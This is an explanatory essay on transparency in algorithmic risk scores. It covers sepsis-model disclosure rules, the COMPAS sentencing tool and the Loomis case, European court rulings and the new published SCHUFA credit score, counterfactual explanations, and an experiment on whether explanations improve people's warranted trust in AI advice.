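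A silent trial can't show what will happen after the hospital changes how it works. Suppose a hospital tells its nurses to start antibiotics for every patient with a high fever. Antibiotics used to indicate that a doctor had examined the patient and suspected something worse, but now they indicate a fever. A model that relies on them will start giving high scores to many people without sepsis. If the hospital had been told that antibiotics predict sepsis because doctors order them when they suspect it, it could have foreseen the problem. Retraining on local records can fix the model, but only after enough patients have been treated under the new policy.

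The same goes for new kinds of patient. A hospital that opens a cancer ward can learn from the earlier results that the first version may do worse there. But a hospital that opens a transplant ward needs to know why that version did worse with cancer patients to judge whether it will also do worse with transplant patients.

### A disclosure rule about to end

US regulation briefly required developers to disclose many of these facts. ONC, the office in the health department that certifies medical-records software, issued the HTI-1 rule in January (2024). From January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool had to give its users 31 facts about the tool, called "source attributes". Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

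Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these cover: who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds out-of-scope uses and whether the tool relies on certain demographic, social or health data. Users must be able to read all of this in plain language. The rule also required developers to manage their tools' risks.

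These disclosures would help a hospital answer the first set of questions, about definitions, patients and performance. They would help less with the second set, because neither list covers why a feature predicts the outcome. A developer could comply with the rule by naming antibiotic orders as an input, without mentioning that the orders reflect a doctor's suspicion.

The health department proposed dropping the source attributes in December 2025, in a rule known as HTI-5. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* explains that the department saw no demonstrated clinical benefit and wanted to follow the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, but the final version, published on October 28, 2026, removes only 14. It still ends both the source attributes and the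 risk-management duty. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, so as of early December, developers still have to make the disclosures for about three more weeks.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while caring for patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety, not clinicians at the bedside. That objection seems right, since those staff would compare a developer's definition of sepsis with their own. The FDA also doesn't review many of the tools inside records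 software.

The history of the sepsis model partly supports both sides. Epic had given customers an AUC for the first version, but only outside tests showed how little they could learn from it. For the second version, Epic's own tests gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, broadly in line with what Wong and colleagues found. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. Large hospital groups can probably insist on that, but a small hospital that depends on one company for all its records has less bargaining power.

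## COMPAS: inferring the workings of a secret risk score

Many defendants in American courts receive a score from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret. Hospitals could test the sepsis model on thousands of their own patients without seeing its formula, but a defendant with a single COMPAS score can't test the model that way.

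Staff fill in the COMPAS questionnaire using the person's criminal file and an interview. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* reports 137 questions and 43 scales. Some questions are about arrests, and others are about money, friends and how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage. Many of the questions are for a separate assessment of what help the person needs. The risk scores run from 1 to 10 and rank the person against a comparison group.

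The company's guide for practitioners gives an equation for the raw score behind the violence ranking, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce. With the weights numbered, it is:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are subscales, each computed from several answers. The guide omits the weights and the method for combining answers into a subscale. If the equation is right, COMPAS is about as simple as the pneumonia team's logistic regression, and only secrecy keeps people from reading it.

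### What Loomis asked to see

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for sentencing included COMPAS scores for his risk of misconduct before trial, any new crime and violent crime, and all three were high. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record in ruling out probation. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

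Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that nobody could check the scores' accuracy without seeing how COMPAS weighs its factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had seen everything the judge had, could correct any of the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. A defendant can catch a wrong answer this way, but not a wrong weight or a mistake in the calculation.

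The court did restrict how judges use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must warn them that:

- the company has kept the weights and calculations secret;
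- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- Northpointe designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Secrecy made it hard for the court to rule on what COMPAS does with a defendant's sex. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, which would add points to men's scores. The state said that COMPAS scores everyone the same way and then ranks men against men and women against women, which would favour men. For example, a raw score higher than 65% of men's scores and 85% of women's would give a man a 7 and a woman a 9. The court held that using sex makes the scores more accurate and allowed it without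 establishing which account was true. *Injustice Ex Machina* quotes a concurring opinion by Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers.

The requirement for independent reasons is also hard to apply to a secret score. Loomis's judge cited "your history on supervision" and the risk assessment as separate reasons for refusing probation. But the COMPAS report included questions about arrests on probation and returns to custody on parole, so the judge may have counted some of the same facts twice. Without the weights, nobody could tell how much those facts had affected the score. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that.

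The judge couldn't have learned what effect a sentence would have, even from the full formula. The American Bar Association has warned that imprisoning low-risk offenders alongside higher-risk ones may make them more likely to reoffend. A judge choosing between prison and probation would want a forecast for each, but COMPAS gives a single score.

### ProPublica's regression and the shape of the age curve

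The best-known criticism of COMPAS is *Machine Bias*, published by the news organisation ProPublica two months before the Loomis ruling. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compares the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Black defendants who didn't reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been labelled higher risk. A later analysis in the AI Incident Database puts the rate of these false alarms at 40% for black defendants and 25% for white ones. Anyone with the scores and the arrest records can check this without the formula.

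ProPublica also tested whether race was related to the scores among otherwise similar people by fitting a logistic regression that predicted a high score from race, age, sex and criminal history. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that black defendants had greater odds of a high score even after ProPublica controlled for the other factors and for whether defendants went on to reoffend.

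Rudin and colleagues object that ProPublica had to guess how COMPAS uses age. Its regression sorted people into three broad age bands and treated everyone in a band alike. But the scores seem to fall with every year of age, and fastest among the young. For the violence score, their estimates are:

| Age | Fall in raw score per extra year |
|---|---|
| Up to about 22 | 0.205 |
| About 22 to 35 | 0.070 |
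| About 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| Over about 48 | 0.026 |

A made-up example shows how this could produce a false effect of race. Imagine a score that depends only on age, following this curve, and an age band that contains only 27-year-olds and 42-year-olds. The 27-year-olds score 0.83 points higher. If 70% of the black defendants in the band are 27, but only 30% of the white defendants are, the black average will be 0.33 points higher. A regression that controls for age only by band will attribute those 0.33 points to race.

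To find the curve without the formula, Rudin and colleagues used the fact that every part of the published equation except the two ages should either raise the score or leave it unchanged. At any age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone on a first arrest with nothing else that raises the score. The lower edge of a plot of everyone's score against age should then show the effect of age alone. That edge would be a straight line if the published equation were right, but it is curved.

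This works only if the data include such a person at most ages, and Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 answers behind the vocation/education and substance abuse subscales. Perhaps the effect of age is linear, but hardly any 19-year-olds have steady jobs, so even the lowest-risk ones get some vocational points. The lower edge would then be steep at young ages even though the effect of age was linear. ProPublica's age bands would still be too coarse, because scores would fall with age along a curve.

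Rudin and colleagues went further and concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are known. They subtracted their age curve from the general score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. In the linear model, adding race reduced the typical error only from 0.573 to 0.562. But a small gain in accuracy can hide a sizeable gap. With two groups of equal size, a gap of g between their averages adds g²/4 to the squared error of a model that ignores it, so:

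g ≈ 2 × √(0.573² − 0.562²) ≈ 0.22

By their own curve for the general score, that gap equals the effect of being four years younger, for anyone under 33. This estimate is rough because the real groups aren't equal in size, and the missing answers about work and schooling could explain such a gap. Still, it means ProPublica's conclusion was unproven rather than refuted.

Two of the company's researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied that the guide's equation was an informal description for practitioners, and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign that COMPAS may transform age nonlinearly. They also pointed out that a reporter would naturally take an equation literally.

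Jackson and Mendoza had stronger technical objections. COMPAS counts arrests, but Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between the general score and criminal history, which weakens their earlier finding that the link was surprisingly faint. Jackson and Mendoza also noted that age at first arrest had been an input in every test of whether current age still mattered after subtracting the curve. Because the two ages are related, adding current age might barely improve the predictions even if it still mattered. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had found no dependence on age at first arrest either.

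The company could have settled the argument about age by publishing the transformation. Outsiders could show that the published equation didn't fit the scores but couldn't identify the one that did. By contrast, ProPublica had released its data and code, so others could find its mistakes. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an important error in how ProPublica had built the two-year data, which many later studies had reused.

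### One wrong answer

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation when the parole board denied him parole because of a high COMPAS score, according to the AI Incident Database. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that the staff member who did the assessment had mistakenly ticked "yes" instead of "no" on one question.

Rodríguez could prove the error but not that it mattered, since the answer might have had almost no weight. So he compared results with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19, according to The Society Pages, and the prison then reassessed another man with only that answer changed. This was close to an experiment on the formula, because one input changed while the rest stayed the same. Rodríguez could do it because he had been in prison long enough to know people with similar histories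 who would show him their scores. If he had known the weights, he could have calculated the error's effect by subtraction. Without them, he still couldn't explain that effect to the board at his next hearing, where it had the same faulty score.

Jackson and Mendoza point out that agencies using COMPAS have full access to its variables and scoring logic. So the prison could, in principle, have checked. But the prisoner, who has the best reason to check and knows the true answers, doesn't have that access.

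Nobody knows how common such errors are. If staff got 1% of answers wrong and errors were independent, about 75% of the 137-question questionnaires would have at least one mistake and 40% would have two or more. That is fewer than Rudin and colleagues suggest; they say almost every questionnaire would contain several mistakes at that rate. About 23% of questionnaires, still a large share, would have at least one mistake in the 26 questions that can affect the violence score.

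Some scores in the Broward data look wrong. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including battery on a police officer and attempted armed robbery, got a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. A typing error may have caused this, or the formula may give such a history little weight. Rudin and colleagues can't tell which, or whether the score was a mistake at all.

A public formula gives the defence, the prosecution or a clerk a chance to redo the sum, but it doesn't prevent typing errors. In one reported California case, somebody entered a defendant's record wrongly into a simple scoring system, and the defendant was released before trial and killed a bystander.

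### Short rules with similar accuracy

Rudin and colleagues doubt that courts need a secret formula at all. They give an example produced by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules and discards whole families of lists once it can prove that none of them will win. The list predicts an arrest for three groups:

- men aged 19 or 20;
- anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences;
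- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. Jackson and Mendoza objected that the algorithm that searches for the rules isn't simple. That is true, but a defendant needs to understand the rules, not how a computer found them.

Rudin and colleagues don't recommend using this list. It classes a 19-year-old man with a clean record as a likely reoffender, but not an 18-year-old man with three prior offences. It also uses sex, but only for people aged 19 and 20, which is the kind of fact Loomis couldn't establish about COMPAS.

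They cite earlier studies in which readable models predicted reoffending as accurately as complicated ones, including on the Broward data. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). According to the AI Incident Database's summary, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, people who saw only seven facts about each defendant were right 62% of the time, and a model with two features, age and number of prior convictions, was as accurate as COMPAS.

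Equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of them assess needs and don't affect the risk score. This correction does little to justify a complicated model. The company's other objection, that the study had no independent sample for validation, is more serious, because a small model fitted to one county's records may do well there and badly elsewhere, and COMPAS has to work in many places. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) criticise the widespread use of such datasets as benchmarks for comparing algorithms. Another limitation is that the outcome in these data is arrest, which depends on where police look as well as on who commits crimes.

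Rudin claims in the 2018 paper on black-box models that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. The claim doesn't cover raw pixels or sound, where one number means little by itself. Wheeler provides independent support from criminal justice in *New paper*, which discusses a prize-winning model of reoffending. Wheeler finds that with about 20,000 records, regression is nearly equivalent to methods based on decision trees, and explains that machine learning needs very large datasets. If so, complex models might outperform regression with more records.

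The models may also have tied because rearrest is hard to predict from court files. It depends on jobs, friends, policing and luck, most of which the files don't record, so a more complex model may gain little. A tie at 65% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about problems where the features contain more information. The pneumonia records are a better test because the models there were much more accurate. The readable curves were still about as accurate as the complex models, though logistic regression was slightly less accurate. So the accuracy lost by using a readable model also depends on which readable models people have tried.

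### Many models, nearly the same accuracy

Rudin explains these ties by the Rashomon set, the collection of all models whose error is close to that of the best one. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. If L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the best model in some family, the set contains every f in the family for which:

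L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

The number ε is the amount of extra error people will accept, such as one percentage point. Rudin argues that many datasets allow a large set of good models, and that a large set is likely to include a readable one. This is a reason to search for a readable model, though for some problems all the good models could be complicated.

Models in the set can treat the same person very differently. Two models that are each right about 650 of 1,000 defendants could disagree about as many as 700 of them, if they never make a mistake about the same person. Because the two are equally accurate, somebody has to decide on other grounds which one a court should use. For models made of curves, *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) approximates the whole set, so that a user can search it for a model that meets a condition, such as that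 risk never rises with age.

Outsiders can learn only so much about COMPAS, because many different models imitate its scores about equally well. Rudin and colleagues found that for every model of the scores that used race, there was another almost as accurate that didn't. They used this against ProPublica, but a good imitation without race also doesn't show that COMPAS itself ignores race or things closely related to it. They mention a more cautious approach by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), who considered all the models that imitate COMPAS well and looked for the ones that depend on race most and least. This gives a range instead of a single answer. If the true formula is among the models considered, its dependence on race lies somewhere in the range, but only someone with the formula can say where.

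## Credit scores in Europe: courts, trade secrets and a published formula

A mobile phone company in Austria refused to give a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check had rated her too great a risk. The check came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments. When the customer, whom the courts call CK, asked how Dun & Bradstreet had calculated her score, it said this was a trade secret. Loomis had met the same obstacle in Wisconsin, but CK could rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people who face fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

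According to the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested very good credit, although the phone company had turned her down for bad credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her a better explanation. It sent nothing more, and when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the company had already done enough. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what a meaningful explanation has to contain.

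### What counts as an explanation

The Vienna court had appointed an expert, who said CK should get the facts about her that went into the score, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which the formula treats different facts as the same. The expert said she should also get the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have recalculated her own score and used other people's scores to check that the company had sent her the real formula.

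The Court of Justice required less when it ruled on February 27, 2025. The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, briefly and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. It can't use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. But it doesn't have to disclose the whole algorithm, and sending her a complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is short or clear. The Court reasoned that the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, and that they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons for it.

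The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. If the score CK saw did differ from the one behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference. However, the Court gave CK no way to check for herself whether an explanation is faithful. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to tell if the decision was really based on it. The Court replied that she has a separate right to check that her personal data are correct. That right helps with errors such as a wrong address, but a company can hold accurate data about a customer and still give a false account of how it weighed them.

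According to the SAFE Finance Blog, this reading probably doesn't help consumers and leaves no market for domain experts. The second point seems fair, because a customer who can't read a formula could take it to someone who can, and one expert could check it for thousands of customers. An explanation short enough for everyone to follow will often lack the detail an expert needs to test it.

### Who sees the secret

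German law used to favour credit-scoring companies. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the score formula, the weights and the choice of comparison groups as trade secrets, and held that protecting them outweighed people's interest in transparency (Blasek, 2025).

Under the 2025 ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must hand the material to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer sees. They must decide case by case, so the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a secret. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have.

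This is better than letting the company decide what to withhold. A judge can check whether the explanation matches the formula, which the judges in Loomis's case could not do. But the judge may need an expert's help, and a customer who sees only part of the material can't point out mistakes in the rest.

### How SCHUFA won its appeals and lost its main argument

People have a right to this kind of explanation only if the decision was automated, and credit agencies used to say that they didn't make automated decisions. SCHUFA, the dominant agency in Germany, holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (vzbv, 2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations. When a bank refused someone a loan, the bank would blame the SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA would say that the bank had made the decision. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares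 this to a game of ping-pong.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held in Case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender's choice depends heavily on it. Bloomberg Law's *EU Court Delivers Blow to Consumer Credit Rating Firm Schufa* (2023) reported that the GDPR therefore prohibits lenders from giving the score "a determining role". The GDPR makes exceptions, for example if the customer explicitly consents. After the ruling, people still had to prove how the bank had used their score.

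Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with that problem on October 21, 2026, in four nearly identical cases. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them, I ZR 227/25. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent a man a letter with a table of every score it had given companies about him over the past year. The scores were supposed to be the probability that he would meet his obligations. For enquiries from the same bank, they ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA didn't explain why in the letter.

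Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, explains that SCHUFA calculated different probabilities for different purposes, so the bank may have asked about more than one kind of contract. Or the man's records may have changed between enquiries. The cause matters to him because he could dispute a wrong entry in his records but could do nothing about the bank's choice of score. The letter rated each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" down to "–", but he couldn't tell from those ratings which explanation was right.

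An appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell the man the weights of the criteria that influenced his score "most strongly" and to explain the score's informative value. The Federal Court of Justice found both phrases too vague. It also found that the Dresden court should have asked whether the score had actually affected him. It therefore set the order aside and sent the case back. SCHUFA won all four appeals this way.

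Dresden skipped the step that determines when the fuller duty to explain arises. SCHUFA has to explain a score only if another company relied mainly on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA also calculated a "base score", which was 20.22% for this man, and says that it never sent that score to companies. If that is true, the GDPR doesn't oblige SCHUFA to explain the base score to him. Hubrig objects that people now get to see the method only after they have lost a loan or a flat because of it, and argues that the right of access should also let them question it beforehand.

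Customers still carry the burden of proof, but the court requires them to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one connected with it, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was the main reason for the decision, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on that. Six appeal courts had required more. One of them, in Nuremberg, had held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that it wasn't enough that the score might have influenced the lender. Banks' legal duty to assess borrowers themselves doesn't help SCHUFA, because it doesn't show how much weight they give the score in practice.

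Hubrig calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule: if the score is sent to the bank and a refusal follows, the score is presumed to have caused the refusal. The comparison makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, because a low score and a refusal can have a common cause, such as a missed loan payment that also appears in the bank's own files. The bank might then have refused the customer whatever the score was, so the presumption will sometimes be wrong. But the customer can't see how the bank decided, and without the presumption the right to an explanation would be almost impossible to use.

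If Dresden finds that a score did decide the matter, the 2023 letter won't be enough. SCHUFA will have to explain how it arrived at the rating for each type of data and how it weighed the types against one another. It will also have to explain obvious puzzles, such as why the scores differ so widely. Following the Court of Justice, the court rejected SCHUFA's general argument that this would reveal a trade secret, although in 2014 it had itself protected the weights, among other things.

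The judges held, however, that the GDPR gives no right to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. A customer can therefore find out how SCHUFA weighed a late payment, but not how often people with the same score pay. A hospital choosing a sepsis model would consider how often patients with a given score develop sepsis at least as important as how the model weighs each input.

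Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a new rule on scoring, took effect on November 20, 2026 as part of the act that implements the EU's Consumer Credit Directive. Germany was late in implementing the directive. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) gives the deadline as November 20, 2025. The consumer federation vzbv calls section 37a the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring in Germany, with more specific requirements on transparency and on the data that agencies may use. It also wants lawmakers to ensure that the rule covers every score lenders buy from outside. People will still enforce their individual rights through the GDPR, so the October judgments remain important.

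### A score that applicants can add up

SCHUFA had begun to replace its old scores by the time the court ruled on them. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reported in March that people would be able to calculate the new score themselves. It runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA says it is the sum of the points given for twelve criteria. Customers and companies see the same score. The old system used 250 variables, according to Profee's *SCHUFA 2026 update*.

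Expatica lists criteria including payment defaults, the age of a person's oldest bank account and oldest credit card, time at the current address, and recent loans and enquiries. Having no payment defaults earns up to 264 points, by far the largest figure either guide mentions. The age of the oldest bank contract is worth up to 69 points, according to Profee.

The published formula is what the first section called a readable model, and it is simpler than the curves that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records. It also gives people more than the judges could have ordered, because they can read the formula without first losing a contract and don't have to trust a summary of it.

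In the example below, a 24-year-old applicant wants to buy furniture in instalments from a shop that requires 670 points. The 264 and the 69 are the maximum points just mentioned. The other points and the shop's minimum are made up.

| Criterion | Applicant's record | Points | Alternative record | Points | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None | 264 | – | – | – |
| Oldest bank contract | 4 years | 30 | Over 15 years | 69 | 683 |
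| Current address | 3 months | 10 | 5 years | 40 | 674 |
| Enquiries in the past year | 3 | 40 | None | 75 | 679 |
| Instalment loans in the past year | 1 | 50 | None | 70 | 664 |
| Other seven criteria | – | 250 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | | **644** | | | |

The applicant is 26 points short. The last column shows the total if the record changes on one criterion and stays the same on the other eleven.

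### What would have had to differ

"With no enquiries in the past year, you would have had 679 points and got the furniture" is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the model to give another output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining automated decisions this way in 2018. In CK's case, the Court of Justice said that the Vienna court could accept a similar explanation, which would tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

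One attraction is that a company can produce such a statement without revealing its formula. If f is the model, x the applicant's record and x′ an altered record, the usual task is to find the x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 670

Here d measures how different the two records are. A computer can search for x′ by trying altered records on the model, even if the model is too complicated to read. The result is faithful in a narrow sense, because anyone with access to the model can enter x′ and check whether it passes.

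Choosing d is difficult. Any one of three changes in the table would be enough. If d counts the points gained, the nearest alternative is the longer stay at the address, which adds 30. If d measures how long the applicant would have to wait, the enquiries are nearest, because they stop counting after a year, while the longer stay would take almost five. The third change, an older bank contract, would have required the applicant to open the account before the age of nine.

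All three explanations are true, and a company that sends only one can choose which. It might mention the enquiries rather than admit that it penalises people for moving house. The applicant also wouldn't learn from a single explanation that the missing 26 points are few compared with the 264 for paying on time. With the whole table, the applicant can work out every counterfactual without depending on the company's choice. Counterfactual explanations are therefore most useful for models that have no such table, but it is also hardest to tell what an explanation of those models leaves out.

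A counterfactual also changes one input at a time, but people can seldom do that. If the applicant makes no enquiries and takes no loans for a year, the bank contract and the address will also each be a year older, so the real gain could be more than the 35 points in the explanation. Someone who switches to a cheaper bank may make an enquiry and lose an old contract on the same day.

The table makes mistakes easier to contest. vzbv reports that one man told his local consumer centre that SCHUFA had the wrong date for his move and would correct it only if he paid for a certificate from the registry. A person in that position can at least use the table to calculate how many points the error takes off their score and decide whether the fee is worth paying. Rodríguez, the prisoner with the wrong answer in his COMPAS file, had to find other prisoners with similar answers to get even a rough idea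 of how the error affected his score.

Publishing the score doesn't reveal how a lender decides, though. The shop set its limit of 670 itself, and SCHUFA says its score is only one of the various data that banks use in their checks. An applicant who can reproduce the 644 exactly may still not know why the bank rejected them.

### Age without a date of birth

The old scores could use a person's date of birth and gender, according to Rijo, although SCHUFA and the claimants disagreed about how much each type of data counted. SCHUFA says the new score does not use age, sex, origin or name as criteria (Biallo, 2026). Yet a 22-year-old complained to a consumer centre in Saxony that the score treats normal features of being young as risks.

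The formula doesn't contain age, but it can still put young people at a disadvantage because it contains several things that only older people can have. Someone who opened a first bank account at 18 can't have one older than four years at the age of 22. Another complainant objected to needing to have held a credit card for more than 15 years, which nobody who got a first card at 18 could do before turning 33. Two people of different ages with identical records get the same score, which wouldn't happen if the formula counted age directly. This doesn't help young people much, because they can't have the same record as a 50-year-old with several decades of accounts.

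### Complaints about the new score

The complaints come from a June 2026 report by vzbv, which draws on detailed cases from its members' advice centres between March and May. The centres select striking cases, so these don't show how common the problems are.

Several people said their rating had fallen when the new system arrived, though their finances had not changed. One had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, and got 695 points. None of the criteria in Expatica's list measures savings, so two people with the same record of accounts and loans would get the same score even if one was rich and the other had nothing. A score of 695 could still be a correct forecast for the group as a whole, but the man's savings give him good reason to think it is wrong for him.

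Other people had asked SCHUFA why their rating had dropped and received only general information. A table of points for the new score isn't enough to explain a drop from "excellent" to "acceptable". SCHUFA would also have to explain the old score, which it resisted in court for years.

The most interesting complaints came from people who understood the rules and found them absurd. They lost points for changing to a cheaper provider, or because companies had made enquiries about them, which they couldn't control. One asked what their flat had to do with their finances. Another asked whether it was really better to have lived on credit for longer. These people already knew how many points they had lost. They wanted to know why someone who has just moved house should be less likely to pay a bill. SCHUFA could point to the row in the table, which would explain the model accurately and completely,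 but answering their question requires an explanation of why people miss payments.

### Why old accounts could predict repayment

A made-up example shows how the age of a bank account could predict repayment without affecting it. Out of 1,000 borrowers, half have a steady income. Of these, 80% have an old bank account and 98% repay. Of the 500 with an unsteady income, 20% have an old account and 88% repay. Among people with the same kind of income, the age of the account makes no difference at all. In Pearl's notation:

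P(repay | old account) = 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.96
P(repay | newer account) = 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.90
P(repay | do(old account)) = 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.93

A lender that can't see people's income is right to prefer people with old accounts, because 4% of them default, compared with 10% of everyone else. But giving everyone an old account would leave the overall default rate unchanged at 7%.

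Other criteria may help cause defaults as well as predict them. A person with several loans has less money left each month, so taking on another loan could well cause a default. A past default might be both a sign and a cause, since it can indicate low income and can also leave a person with extra fees to pay. Neither the points nor the counterfactual explanation shows which criteria are causes and which are only signs. "With an older account you would have had 683 points" is a true causal statement about the score, but someone could easily mistake it for advice on becoming a safer borrower.

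Publication makes the distinction more important, because people can now act on the table. vzbv found that some people already feel forced to stay with their providers to protect their scores. In the example, suppose people start keeping old accounts they would otherwise have closed. After some years, 90% of those with a steady income and 60% of the others have an old account.

| | Borrowers with an old account | Forecast defaults among them | Actual defaults among them |
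|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| After people adapt | 750 | 30 | 45 |

Nobody has become worse at repaying, and there are still 70 defaults among the 1,000 borrowers. But the lender expected 30 defaults among people with old accounts and gets 45, because an old account is now a weaker sign of income. So companies that cite gaming as a reason for secrecy have a reasonable fear. It applies much less to criteria that cause repayment or default. If people respond to the table by taking out fewer loans they can't afford, their scores go up and so do their chances of repaying.

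Someone who knew why old accounts predict repayment could foresee the problem, as with the antibiotic orders in the sepsis model. SCHUFA has already experienced something similar. It says that its previous scores dated from 2016 and that people's behaviour had since changed, with more very small loans and more use of comparison sites.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing such a decline. SCHUFA's published answers to questions about the new score include no AUC and no default rates by score, and vzbv is asking lawmakers how they will ensure that the models are valid. Anyone can now check whether SCHUFA has added up the points correctly, but they would need repayment records to check whether people with 644 points default at the same rate as last year.

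## Apartment-price experiments: whether explanations improve trust

SCHUFA's published table lets people check their own scores, but a lender, doctor or judge who acts on a model's output needs to know when to ignore it. Warranted trust means relying on a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An explanation can increase people's trust in a model without making that trust more warranted.

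In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people got advice from an AI that combined several kinds of input and was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall advice, and another also saw explanations and the AI's advice based on each kind of input alone.

| | Overall advice only | With explanations and separate advice |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
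| Overruled wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Did one or the other, across all cases | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The second group's higher figure in the bottom row reflects a greater willingness to follow the AI, including when the AI was wrong, rather than an improvement in warranted trust. The gap between how often people followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice barely changed, from 11.6 percentage points to 12.8. Following the AI more often raised the bottom row because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time and people had followed correct and wrong advice at the same rates as in the experiment, the bottom row would have fallen from 53.4% in the first group to 52.2% in the second. In the actual experiment, a person who followed every piece of advice without reading it would have scored 75%, better than either group.

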